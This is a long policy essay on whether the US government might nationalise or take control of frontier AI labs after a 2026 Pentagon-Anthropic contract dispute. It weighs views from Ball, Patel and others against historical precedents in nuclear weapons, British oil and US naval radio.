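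The internet is a related precedent. Grogan notes that the US government runs classified networks, physically separate from the public internet, and expects AI to develop a separate classified track for the same reasons. He argues that states always bring technologies this important under their authority for national security purposes, whether they began in public or private hands. That claim is only about national security uses, so it is compatible with the state leaving the rest of the technology alone, as the American government mostly did with the commercial internet.

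Military contracts also give the seller more say than the Pentagon's position in 2026 implied. Dean Ball points out that they routinely limit how the military may use a product. A telecommunications contract may exclude certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a jet only for certain conditions. He distinguishes saying that a jet isn't certified above some altitude from saying that the pilot may not fly it there. Anthropic's limits seemed to him, at least in part, more like the second, but no law forbids such terms.

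The weak point in the comparison is that the frontier labs don't depend on government money as Lockheed does. Lockheed obeys the Pentagon because it can sell to hardly anyone else without the government's approval, but the government is, as Thompson observed, a minor customer for the labs. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel considers what would happen if the Pentagon made large technology companies choose between their AI provider and a defence contract worth a tiny fraction of their revenue. He thinks most would drop the Pentagon. A government that wants the labs to obey it as contractors do will therefore have to compel them by law, or use its control over things they need, such as permits for power stations. Patel lists several such forms of leverage and concludes that the government has far more of it over private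 companies than he had realised. That supports the prediction that governments will control the labs without owning them, though the control would look more like regulation, or in bad cases bullying, than procurement.

### Ball on property and the rule of law

Ball helped to draft the Trump administration's AI policy and left before the dispute with Anthropic. In *Clawed*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in March 2026, he treats the dispute as an attack on private property. He grants that the government had a fair complaint about the contract, but says it could have cancelled the contract and written a purchasing rule to keep conditions like Anthropic's out of classified work, including those that reach the Pentagon through subcontractors. Instead it tried to punish the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Ball summarises the message to every other business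 as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

As a test case, Ball imagines the military asking to buy the search records of individual people all over the world from Google, and threatening to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he sees no difference in principle. The government would pay, so it wouldn't exactly be stealing, but an owner who can't set terms or refuse to sell has lost the main thing that property is supposed to secure. On this view, a state can destroy private ownership even if the owner keeps the shares, and the soft nationalisation researchers' prediction would give Ball little comfort.

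Ball also thinks it is a mistake to equate democratic control of AI with government control. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a conversation with Mounk, he asked listeners to imagine a government that owned every bank and could see and block every payment. He said many Americans would feel they had no practical liberty under such a system. He feels much the same about AI. He already uses it so heavily to write and think that he regards it as part of how he exercises free speech. He would keep even extremely powerful systems in private hands, with light regulation.

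Yascha Mounk, his host, saw no good answer. He didn't want private individuals to control technology that might hack into another country's nuclear weapons programme, but he also didn't want the government to control technology that could monitor its citizens. He pointed out that a president can destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons but can't do much with them in domestic politics. AI is useful for both war and domestic politics, so a state that took it over for defence could also use it at home. The Frontier's *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, a podcast on the same dispute, advertised "a secret third thing between nationalization and anarchy", which is roughly what most of these writers are looking for.

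### Patel on obedient machines

Patel predicts that most soldiers, police officers and officials will eventually be AIs, and that AIs will make up 99 percent of the workforce within twenty years. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Patel mentions the East German border guards who wouldn't shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. An army of AIs that always obeyed would remove this protection.

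To illustrate the danger, Patel estimates the cost of using AI to watch the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, if each frame took 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) and a million tokens cost ten cents. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, so the annual bill would drop to $3 billion the next year and $300 million the year after. He says much of this would be legal, since American law already lets the government buy personal data from companies in bulk without a warrant. Until now, the government has lacked the staff to look through all that data.

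Patel agrees with Thompson and Aschenbrenner that it is crazy to entrust such a technology to private companies, but he doesn't see why the government would be any better. In his view, nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, and a government already has a monopoly on violence, so giving it the AI as well concentrates more power than leaving the AI with a company. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, which produced terrible weapons. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, without giving the state the right to requisition every factory.

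This is mostly an argument about what governments should do. A government that wanted to watch every camera would see Patel's calculation as a reason to take control. His worry and Ball's support a prediction only if other people share them and can make the government pay attention.

### Who would defend private ownership

Investors can discourage nationalisation without intending to. Ball argues that if the government may wreck any AI company that displeases it, investors will demand a higher return for lending to the industry or buying its shares. Companies will then build fewer data centres and power plants, which hurts a government that wants to stay ahead of China. But Anthropic found plenty of buyers for its shares in November, eight months after he wrote this. Either the extra return investors demanded was small compared with the expected profits, or they had concluded that the government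 wouldn't carry out its threats. The listing may also help protect the company, since a seizure would now hurt many shareholders.

The government also needs the companies' cooperation. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* describes an administration that wants top-down control but relies on AI companies to help it remake the public sector. If it crushes one of them, it will find it harder to rely on the rest.

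Courts can stop an official act or make it expensive. According to the Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude*, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the supply-chain designation had interfered with the company's freedom to pursue its business without giving it a proper process. The Cato Institute (2026) also cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who thinks Sanders's plan to take shares would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. This protection is limited, because a government willing to pay the compensation can still take the property.

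The prospect of a lawsuit may have restrained the Pentagon before any judge ruled. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, first announced that no military contractor could have "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have cut the company off from its chips and cloud computing, and forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their shares in it. The official notice that later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk was much narrower. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the notice wouldn't be too disruptive, though he considered it illegal. Wiblin (2026) reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Microsoft both supported the case for overturning the designation, presumably because the same thing could happen to them.

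Voters are less reliable supporters of private ownership. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use of their tools as said the military should use them however it wants. Someone who gave the first answer might still support the state owning half of OpenAI. The defenders of private ownership are mostly free-market institutes and trade groups. NetChoice, an industry association, calls government stakes in the labs "a Trojan horse for partial nationalization". The R Street Institute rejects government control whether progressives, populists, national security hawks or the AI companies themselves propose it.

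The last group is a bad sign for private ownership, and so is the Republican Party's conduct. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks politicians who called Democrats socialists for years and now support federal stakes in private companies. The Cato Institute says that once Washington starts buying into companies, people argue only about who should exercise the power and for what purpose. An American government that wanted a stake in a lab for economic reasons might face little organised resistance from either party. A hostile seizure of a whole company would be a much larger step, and nobody has yet tested how voters would react.

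One reason to keep labs private is that foreign customers can leave. Ball predicted that the treatment of Anthropic would encourage other countries to build their own models and would ruin an American AI export programme he had worked on. He also noted that no comparable designation applied to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that its models had become somewhat less risky to use in comparison with American ones. Prospect links the June order that cut off foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's newest models to a growing demand for national control of AI abroad. If the government owned the lab, foreign customers would be buying directly from it, which is unlikely to reassure them. Still, the June order shows that officials were prepared to upset foreign customers when they saw a security reason. Ball adds that customers may have nowhere else to go if American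 models improve fast enough, as he thinks they probably will.

Defenders of private ownership can make a takeover harder, but probably none of them could stop a determined government. They have the most influence when the government's reason is weak, such as anger at a supplier it could replace.

### Competing suppliers

The government can replace a supplier more easily when there are competitors. Patel argues that it could sign a contract with one of half a dozen other companies, which makes its claim that it must override Anthropic's property rights to obtain a vital capability "extremely weak". Switching is usually much less disruptive than a seizure, which would bring lawsuits, frighten investors and possibly drive away staff and slow development.

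Competition protects AI companies' ownership much better than it protects the conditions they set on the use of their models. Patel expects that within twelve months of any frontier model's release, many other developers will be able to train one as good, and some will sell it without conditions. This gives a government a reason not to seize Anthropic, but it also means that Anthropic's refusal achieves little by itself. Patel admires the company for setting an example, but he doubts that corporate courage can solve the problem and wants laws and political norms against AI surveillance instead.

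The argument fails if one lab gets far ahead. Patel agrees that a company shouldn't be private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and nobody could overcome its lead. He expects many companies to compete instead, and he calls this expectation the crux of his disagreement with people who think private actors can't be allowed to shape AI. So he and Thompson disagree more about how the AI industry will develop than about the rights of the state.

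According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a June 2026 summary of his views, the policy analyst expects the leading American AI companies to extend their lead over their followers, which was then about four months. The leaders can use their best models to help build the next ones, spend their revenue on more compute, and keep new models out of competitors' reach. Followers have relied on observing the leading models and training on their outputs, which they can't do with models they can't access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* leaves open whether a handful of labs will pull away or openly available models will remain good enough for most purposes.

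However, Leicht mainly describes a gap between a group of American companies and everyone else. If three American labs pull ahead together, European governments have a serious problem, but the Pentagon still has three suppliers.

The argument from competition also fails if all the suppliers refuse together, but for some purposes the government could wait. A year-old model, or an openly available one with its safeguards removed, is good enough to take notes on a camera feed, as Patel observes, so a joint refusal to help with mass surveillance would delay it by a year or so. Offensive hacking is different because the other side's defences also improve, and last year's model may be useless against them. A joint refusal would therefore give the government a reason to take over a lab only for tasks that need the newest model.

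Competition does not address Noah Smith's fear of companies powerful enough to challenge the state, though. Wiblin questions whether that fear had much to do with the Pentagon's behaviour in 2026. He argues that a government that believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would have worried about the whole industry. It would have tried to keep the designs from leaking to China, asked Congress for new laws and kept AI researchers on its side. Instead, the Pentagon singled out one company over its contract terms and signed with a competitor.

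### If leaders came to fear superintelligence

Wiblin's observation also limits what we can infer from the government's restraint. When the government held back from seizing Anthropic, it believed, by Ball's account, that AI was a normal technology and that AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. It might behave quite differently if it changed its mind about AI.

Readers of the soft nationalisation theory raised objections as soon as it appeared. One didn't necessarily dispute the conclusion, but thought the obstacles to full nationalisation, such as share prices, legal challenges and faith in free markets, would matter a great deal only for an ordinary industry like the railways. This reader expected American leaders to find a way round the economic and legal difficulties if they became convinced that superintelligence was close and might escape control or decide the fate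 of the country. The result would be either full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. Another reader found it strange to expect private companies to be left in charge of decisions that would determine the future of the world, since taking charge of such decisions is what governments are for.

The researchers replied that owning AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares about cyber operations, weapons and keeping technology from China, but much less about running a lab's commercial products, so it's not clear what ownership would add to justify the legal and political trouble. They also expected officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as the researchers who think about superintelligence all day. During those years the government would try milder measures, and whether it went further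 would depend largely on whether they worked.

The reply's claim about timing has held up fairly well. Two years later, the administration was asking for early access to new models and restricting who could use them, but had not bought a lab. But the reply depends on officials having that much time. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, as Leicht and several of the labs expect, a government might go from mild concern to alarm between one model and the next, before it could find out whether its gentler measures were enough.

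The argument that a government can take control without taking ownership is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to a frightened government. Leaders who feared superintelligence would want to halt a training run, lock up the weights, vet the staff and put armed guards round the building. A law could authorise all of this while the shareholders kept their shares. The objectors partly concede the point when they speak of something indistinguishable from nationalisation. But a frightened government would be unlikely to leave the owners any real say, and once it had taken every decision away from them, it might buy them out simply to end the lawsuits.

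### Partnerships between the state and the labs

Some proposals would avoid the choice between private and state ownership by making the government and the companies partners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a joint project of the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies, which would train frontier models in a few heavily guarded facilities. His model is the F-35 programme, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allied countries pay into the programme and receive technology and subcontracts according to what they contribute. He puts the initial cost at $400 billion, roughly what he thinks a very large AI cluster would cost by 2030, and admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

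Belfield compares this plan, an allied partnership, with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks the private project last for legitimacy, security and safety. He ranks the national project first for security but worst for the risks of conflict, racing and misuse by the government that runs it. The allied partnership comes second for security, last for feasibility and first on everything else. These rankings are his own judgement, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate. His financial argument is easier to check against events. He thinks that because investors are already willing to put up enormous sums, the government would rather bring their money into a larger project than shut it out and pay for everything itself.

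A partnership might not stay partly private. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists partnership, nationalisation and a separate government project as the main options for a national effort, and raises the possibility that a project could begin as a partnership and later become fully nationalised. Belfield's plan would eventually fold the remaining frontier projects into the joint one. That would remove the competing suppliers that now give the government an alternative to seizure, and leave a single developer with no close rival. This is the only case in which Patel agrees that the owner should not be private.

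## How far advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons

Thompson and Smith say that no state would let a private company keep nuclear weapons, and Congress did ban this in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima. But it left private companies a larger role in the nuclear industry than the comparison with AI suggests, and it has expanded that role since.

### What Congress took over, and what it gave back

The US Army built the first atomic bombs during the wartime Manhattan Project. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the work to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb). Anyone who already owned some would receive "just compensation". The Commission could let a laboratory or hospital hold, but not own, a small amount that was never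 enough for a weapon.

The Commission also had to own every plant that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could make atomic weapons without the Commission's permission, and the Commission could make them only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.

Congress kept the Manhattan Project's strict secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. It created a category called restricted data, which covered information on how to make atomic weapons, produce fissile material or use that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also cancelled patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissile material or weapons, and promised to compensate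 the owners.

Private companies could still mine uranium, although they needed a licence to sell what they mined, and they could run the Commission's plants under contract.

The monopoly began to loosen after eight years. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, Washington saw less sense in extreme secrecy than in winning allies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*. Republicans in Congress, who had always favoured private nuclear plants, had been drafting changes since 1950. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. The act also let the government share some information about atomic weapons with allies, as Eisenhower (1954) explained in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*.

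Ten years later Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) said that mandatory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". But Congress specified in the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) that the change did not reduce the government's power to regulate nuclear material. In *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, Johnson also welcomed the first privately owned plant for reprocessing spent reactor fuel, although reprocessing can yield plutonium.

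The US government owned all civilian reactor fuel for 18 years, then decided that licences and inspections were enough. It never made that decision about weapons. People who want to treat AI like nuclear technology could therefore mean either arrangement. Sam Altman has suggested an AI agency similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024). Under such an agency, the labs would stay private but need the state's permission to operate.

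### Private staff in government weapons plants

Private organisations work even on the warheads. *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Woolf and Werner, 2021) describes the main American weapons sites as government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site and what is on it, and pays a contractor to manage the work and employ most of the staff. Honeywell runs the Kansas City plant. Triad, a partnership that includes the University of California, runs Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the warheads, relies on such contracts for 90 percent of its mission, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2026). The Pentagon develops and operates the missiles, submarines and aircraft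 that carry the warheads.

This arrangement lets the government change the operator without losing the plant. Workers assemble and dismantle warheads at Pantex, a site in Texas. The government awarded the Pantex contract to a new company in 2024, and that company had taken over by November, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). If the operator refused to cooperate, it would be awkward for the government, but the government would still have all its weapons.

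But ownership doesn't guarantee close control. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, looked at 252 small construction jobs and found that they had cost 14 percent more than the contractors first estimated, and that officials did little to check how the contractors made their estimates. The sums were small, about $37 million in all, but a state can evidently own everything on a site and still know less about the work than the company doing it. The problem would probably be worse at an AI lab, because few officials have trained a frontier model.

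In the AI version, the government would own the most dangerous model weights and the data centres that hold them, while a company's researchers trained and ran the models for a fee. This would nationalise the key assets, but the company would survive and could keep selling its less dangerous products.

Nuclear history is weaker evidence that a state would seize such assets from a private owner. Most of what the Commission received in 1946 already belonged to the government, and the Act told the president to transfer it. Private owners lost some patents and whatever fissile material they had. Congress was deciding whether to give away something the public had paid for, which is much easier than taking over a company funded by its shareholders.

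### The two technologies side by side

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed and paid for it | Governments, using contractors and universities | Mostly private companies and their investors |
| Civilian uses | Electricity, medicine and research | Almost any work done on a computer |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
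| Scarce input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, and weights that stay secret |
| Suppliers | One in each nuclear-armed state, the government | Several American labs and several Chinese ones |
| Effect of a single use | One bomb can destroy a city | No single use had come close by December 2026 |
| Detecting possession | Tests and production plants leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible, but copied weights are not |

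In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defence researchers Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that three of these differences make the analogy misleading: AI is far more general than nuclear technology, it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, and its military value grows with performance instead of arriving all at once.

A complete government takeover would be much more disruptive for AI than it was for nuclear technology in 1946, because AI has so many uses. Hardly any civilian nuclear industry existed then, and Congress relaxed its controls when one developed. AI already has customers throughout the economy, so a government that copied the 1946 law would immediately face the conflict between state control and commercial use that Congress faced only later.

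The point about military value seems to matter even more for a forecast about ownership. AI Frontiers notes that a country with a few crude atomic bombs is much harder to attack than one with none. The bombs also go on deterring attack for decades. A state that seized a stock of bombs would only have to guard and maintain them, but it would have to keep a seized AI lab inventive, because AI models go out of date much faster. Kahn and Horowitz accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

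Kahn and Horowitz mainly criticise plans for an international regime to stop the spread of AI. A government that fails to keep a technology from other countries can still take control of it at home. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons.

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 commentary from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, compares AI less to a nuclear strike than to a nuclear winter, in which harm spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. If that's right, there may never be an AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince everyone that the state must take charge. But the commentary relied on examples such as disinformation and social media. Models that can break into computer networks could do sudden damage, though probably not on the scale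 of a nuclear bomb.

It is also hard to tell who has a dangerous model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) looks for lessons in arms control, beginning with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year. Nuclear explosions at least shake the ground, which helps other countries detect them. An inspector who visits a data centre can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a weapon or answering customers' questions. A state can demand records and send in officials within its own borders, but it may have to guess what is happening abroad. A government that can't tell how far its rival has got will be more anxious to control the best models it has.

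### Gibbons on who decides to release a model

The nuclear comparison has become standard in Washington. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) gives both examples and argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy.

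She thinks one part of the comparison is useful. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Altman and Dario Amodei likewise decide as individuals to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. In both cases, citizens and politicians have worried about giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule.

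But a nuclear weapon does harm directly, within half an hour of the order to use it, while a released AI model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who point out that nothing about nuclear weapons compares to publicly releasing a general tool that its users can improve.

If releasing an AI system is the dangerous step, requiring tests first or banning release would address much of the danger. Nationalisation would do little about one-person control, because it would move the decision from a chief executive to the government, and in the United States perhaps to the president, who can already launch nuclear missiles. Anyone worried about concentrated power should want a release to require several people's agreement, whoever owns the lab.

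### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, rejects the comparison. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel reminded him of Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested that computing power resembles enriched uranium, since it has good and bad uses and nobody wants to ship it to an adversary. Huang called that "a lousy analogy". At Stanford a few weeks later, he called comparing Nvidia's processors with atomic bombs "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

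His main argument is that China can make its own chips. It has abundant energy, about half of the world's AI researchers by his count, and a huge chip industry. Its chips are less advanced, but it can connect more of them. He also complains that Patel's reasoning would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips or electricity.

Patel replied that, by some estimates, China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. This gap would let American labs reach a dangerous ability first and give defenders time to repair their software. He granted that a chip is not a nuclear weapon, but said it "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang conceded that Nvidia's chips were better than Chinese ones, and that it would be bad if a Chinese company were the first to have a model like Mythos.

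Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Huang has an interest in fewer restrictions because they mean more sales, although it quotes a business professor who thinks his optimism is sincere. Amodei has the opposite interest, because limits on chip sales hold back his Chinese competitors.

Huang may well be right that restricting chips would do less to keep AI from China than restricting uranium does to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean the American government will leave AI in private hands. Congress still did not let American companies own nuclear bombs after the Soviet Union learned to make its own fissile material and tested its first bomb in 1949.

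### Equal importance without similar physics

Most of these objections concern how AI works. Defenders of the comparison can reply that a government will respond to what a technology can do for its power and security, not to how it works. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this argument with a thought experiment.

In the essay's hypothetical scenario, President Truman is preparing to invade Japan in the summer of 1945, with enormous losses expected, when a private company calls to say it has tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready. Truman offers to buy them, but the company's board refuses to let him use them on cities. It offers instead to stage a demonstration in an empty place, or to sell him a bomb that disarms itself near large numbers of people, while keeping an arsenal of unrestricted bombs for itself. If Amodei is right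 about AI, the essay argues, the United States is now in this position, and anyone who sides with the company must explain why it deserves such power more than the government does.

The essay adequately explains why a government would not accept the company's terms, and its argument does not require AI to work like a bomb. But in its scenario, Truman has only one possible supplier. If four other companies were selling atomic bombs without conditions, he would buy from one of them. He would then have a worse problem, because five companies would have nuclear arsenals. He would surely want to disarm all of them, including the four that were happy to sell.

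The Pentagon's switch to OpenAI in 2026 looked much more like a change of supplier than an attempt to take AI away from private companies. Officials evidently saw AI as something the armed forces needed, but not yet as too dangerous for any company to have.

A technology's importance is also evidence only of how badly a state will want to control it. The essay leaves out the practical details that determine whether ownership would give the state that control. Owning the fissile material gave the state control in 1946 because plutonium can't be copied or sent electronically.

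### Looking for AI's fissile material

A state that wanted to repeat the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would need to find the part of AI that is both dangerous and scarce. Chips are the usual candidate because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up.

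At home, a government could borrow the exception for small research facilities and require state ownership only of computing clusters above a certain size. That size would be hard to choose because, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't change much from year to year, researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Huang told Patel that most progress in AI had come from better algorithms. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and the rule would gradually cover ordinary businesses and universities. Congress did let the Atomic Energy Commission add newly discovered materials to its list, so a law can allow for technical change, but physicists discovered new bomb materials far less often than AI researchers find better training methods.

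Model weights are a more direct source of danger, but they are scarce only while they remain secret. In this they resemble the restricted data of 1946 more than the plutonium. Congress protected that data with criminal penalties and let contractors' staff work with it once they had passed background checks. It could protect the weights of selected models in the same way and leave the companies in private hands. But secrecy is easier to break than a monopoly on plutonium, and a single leak can end it.

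The combination of weights and computing power may be the closest match to nuclear weapons. Patel pointed out to Huang that a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand. A criminal group with stolen weights might be able to run a few copies, while a state or a cloud company could run huge numbers. A government could therefore limit the scale of an attack by inspecting large data centres, even after it had lost control of the weights.

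### When anyone can download last spring's model

Unlike fissile material, quite good open-weight AI models are free to download. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

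The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. A lab that holds back its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may also be further ahead than comparisons of released models show.

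Still, with a gap of six to ten months, a state that took over the leading lab would have sole use of a given ability for less than a year, unless the lab kept producing better models. That might be long enough to matter in offensive hacking, but it would not keep the ability from criminals or small states for long.

To do that, the government would also have to stop other developers from publishing their weights, and some of the most important developers are in China. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi alarmed investors in July 2026 because it was cheap, nearly as good as the best models and about to be freely available. Congress can't nationalise Kimi's developer. According to the Cairo Review, tighter American control also makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear that Washington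 may cut them off.

The 1950s suggest that a state may relax its monopoly when others catch up, because secrecy then hurts it more than it helps. But the US government relaxed its control only over reactors and information for allies, and it kept the weapons. It also had only one main rival to watch in 1953. If thousands of groups could run a dangerous model, a frightened government might tighten its control over everything it could reach, even if that did little good.

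### Evidence that would change the picture

The comparison with nuclear weapons would become much stronger if a single AI operation disabled a country's air defences or power grid, or if a lab secretly showed officials that its model could do so. It would also strengthen if open-weight models fell years behind in hacking and weapons design, or if training became so expensive that only one company could afford the next model. Either change would give a state something scarce to own. Proof that the first lab to reach some level of ability could stay ahead for good would matter most, since seizing that lab would then give the state a permanent advantage.

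Smith's comparison may soon get a partial test. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so if downloadable models stay six to ten months behind in hacking, anyone should be able to download one about as capable by early 2027. If defenders use the same models to repair their software and the damage stays within the range of ordinary cybercrime, it will be hard to keep describing that level of AI as a weapon of mass destruction. If a small group uses one to shut down hospitals across a country, the comparison will look far better. But the government could not undo the damage by seizing Anthropic, because the dangerous weights would already be public.

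## What states did with oil, radio, aircraft and satellites

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because governments paid for their development from the start. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Hogarth compared machine learning with oil as well as with nuclear technology, because governments became leading players in both fairly quickly. Armed forces have also come to depend on industries that private companies owned first, including oil, radio, military aircraft and satellite internet. If military need leads to state ownership, there should be signs of it in these industries, especially where an owner refused to cooperate.

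### Britain buys an oil company

Before the First World War the Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal, which Britain had plenty of, to oil, which it had to import. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, had found oil in what is now Iran. It started in 1909 with £2 million of capital, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran*. From 1912 the company repeatedly told the government that it needed much more money, which it sometimes struggled to raise from private investors.

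On 20 May 1914 the company and the government signed an agreement that gave the state 51 percent of the shares. The state would buy two million ordinary shares and lend £200,000 through debentures, and the company would supply fuel, according to the Lyttelton Times' *Oil Fuel* (1914). Hansard (1914), the official record of debates, shows that Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked Parliament to authorise £2.2 million. The House of Commons agreed in June, several weeks before Britain entered the war.

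The navy could have secured the fuel with a contract alone. Churchill told the Commons that the state also needed to stop Shell from taking over Anglo-Persian and to control the price of fuel, according to the Stratford Evening Post's *Anglo-Persian Oil Co* (1914). If Shell, which was bigger and partly Dutch, had bought Anglo-Persian, the navy would have kept its contract but lost an independent supplier to bargain with when the contract ended. The Treasury minister Stanley Baldwin later explained that the Admiralty had wanted the oilfield to be worked with British capital and "actually controlled by the Government" (Hansard (1919)).

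Britain also had a diplomatic motive. According to *The Purchase of the British Government's Shares in the British Petroleum Company*, the deal gave it a material stake in a country whose position was vital for containing British rivals, at a time when state aid to British industry had hardly begun.

The company wanted the deal too. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to how the company's dealings with officials led to the purchase. One of those historians, Ronald Ferrier, credits the company's chairman with inspiring the investment. The state bought new shares, so nobody had to give up property. The closest parallel in AI is Sam Altman's private suggestion that the government take a stake in the labs, rather than the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic.

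Parliament authorised a larger holding in 1919, and by the following March the state held shares and debentures with a nominal value of £5.2 million, according to Hansard (1920). It remained a major shareholder until 1987. Britain's majority shareholding gave it control of the company but could not prevent Iran from nationalising the company's Iranian oilfields in 1951.

### The US Navy tries to keep radio

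By 1912 the only important company operating radio stations in the United States was a subsidiary of the British company Marconi. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the navy tried to end this. Howeth, a retired naval captain, sympathises with the officers involved but reports their failures fully.

In December 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, the navy's civilian head, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years and license no more. He argued that this would end interference between stations and duplicated work, and that the government had to control the stations before the first hint of hostilities. The Marconi company objected that a government which both ran stations and regulated its competitors could drive them out of business. Several radio engineers warned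 that state control would discourage invention. Marconi said, however, that it had previously offered its whole organisation to the government for use in a war or national emergency.

The war let Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels take temporary control of private radio stations without a new radio law. On 30 March 1917 he asked President Woodrow Wilson for the immediate operation of private stations that the armed forces could use, and for power to buy some of them for "peace and war" (Daniels, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*). On 6 April Wilson ordered the government to take over the stations it needed for naval communication, and the navy did so the next day.

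During the war the navy also bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal stations, which it could keep afterwards. According to Radio Broadcast, a 1920s magazine, the government ended up owning nearly every shore station in American territory except Marconi's high-power transoceanic stations. Congress had not approved the purchases, and when Daniels returned in December 1918 to ask for a permanent monopoly, Congressman Edmonds accused him of having taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress".

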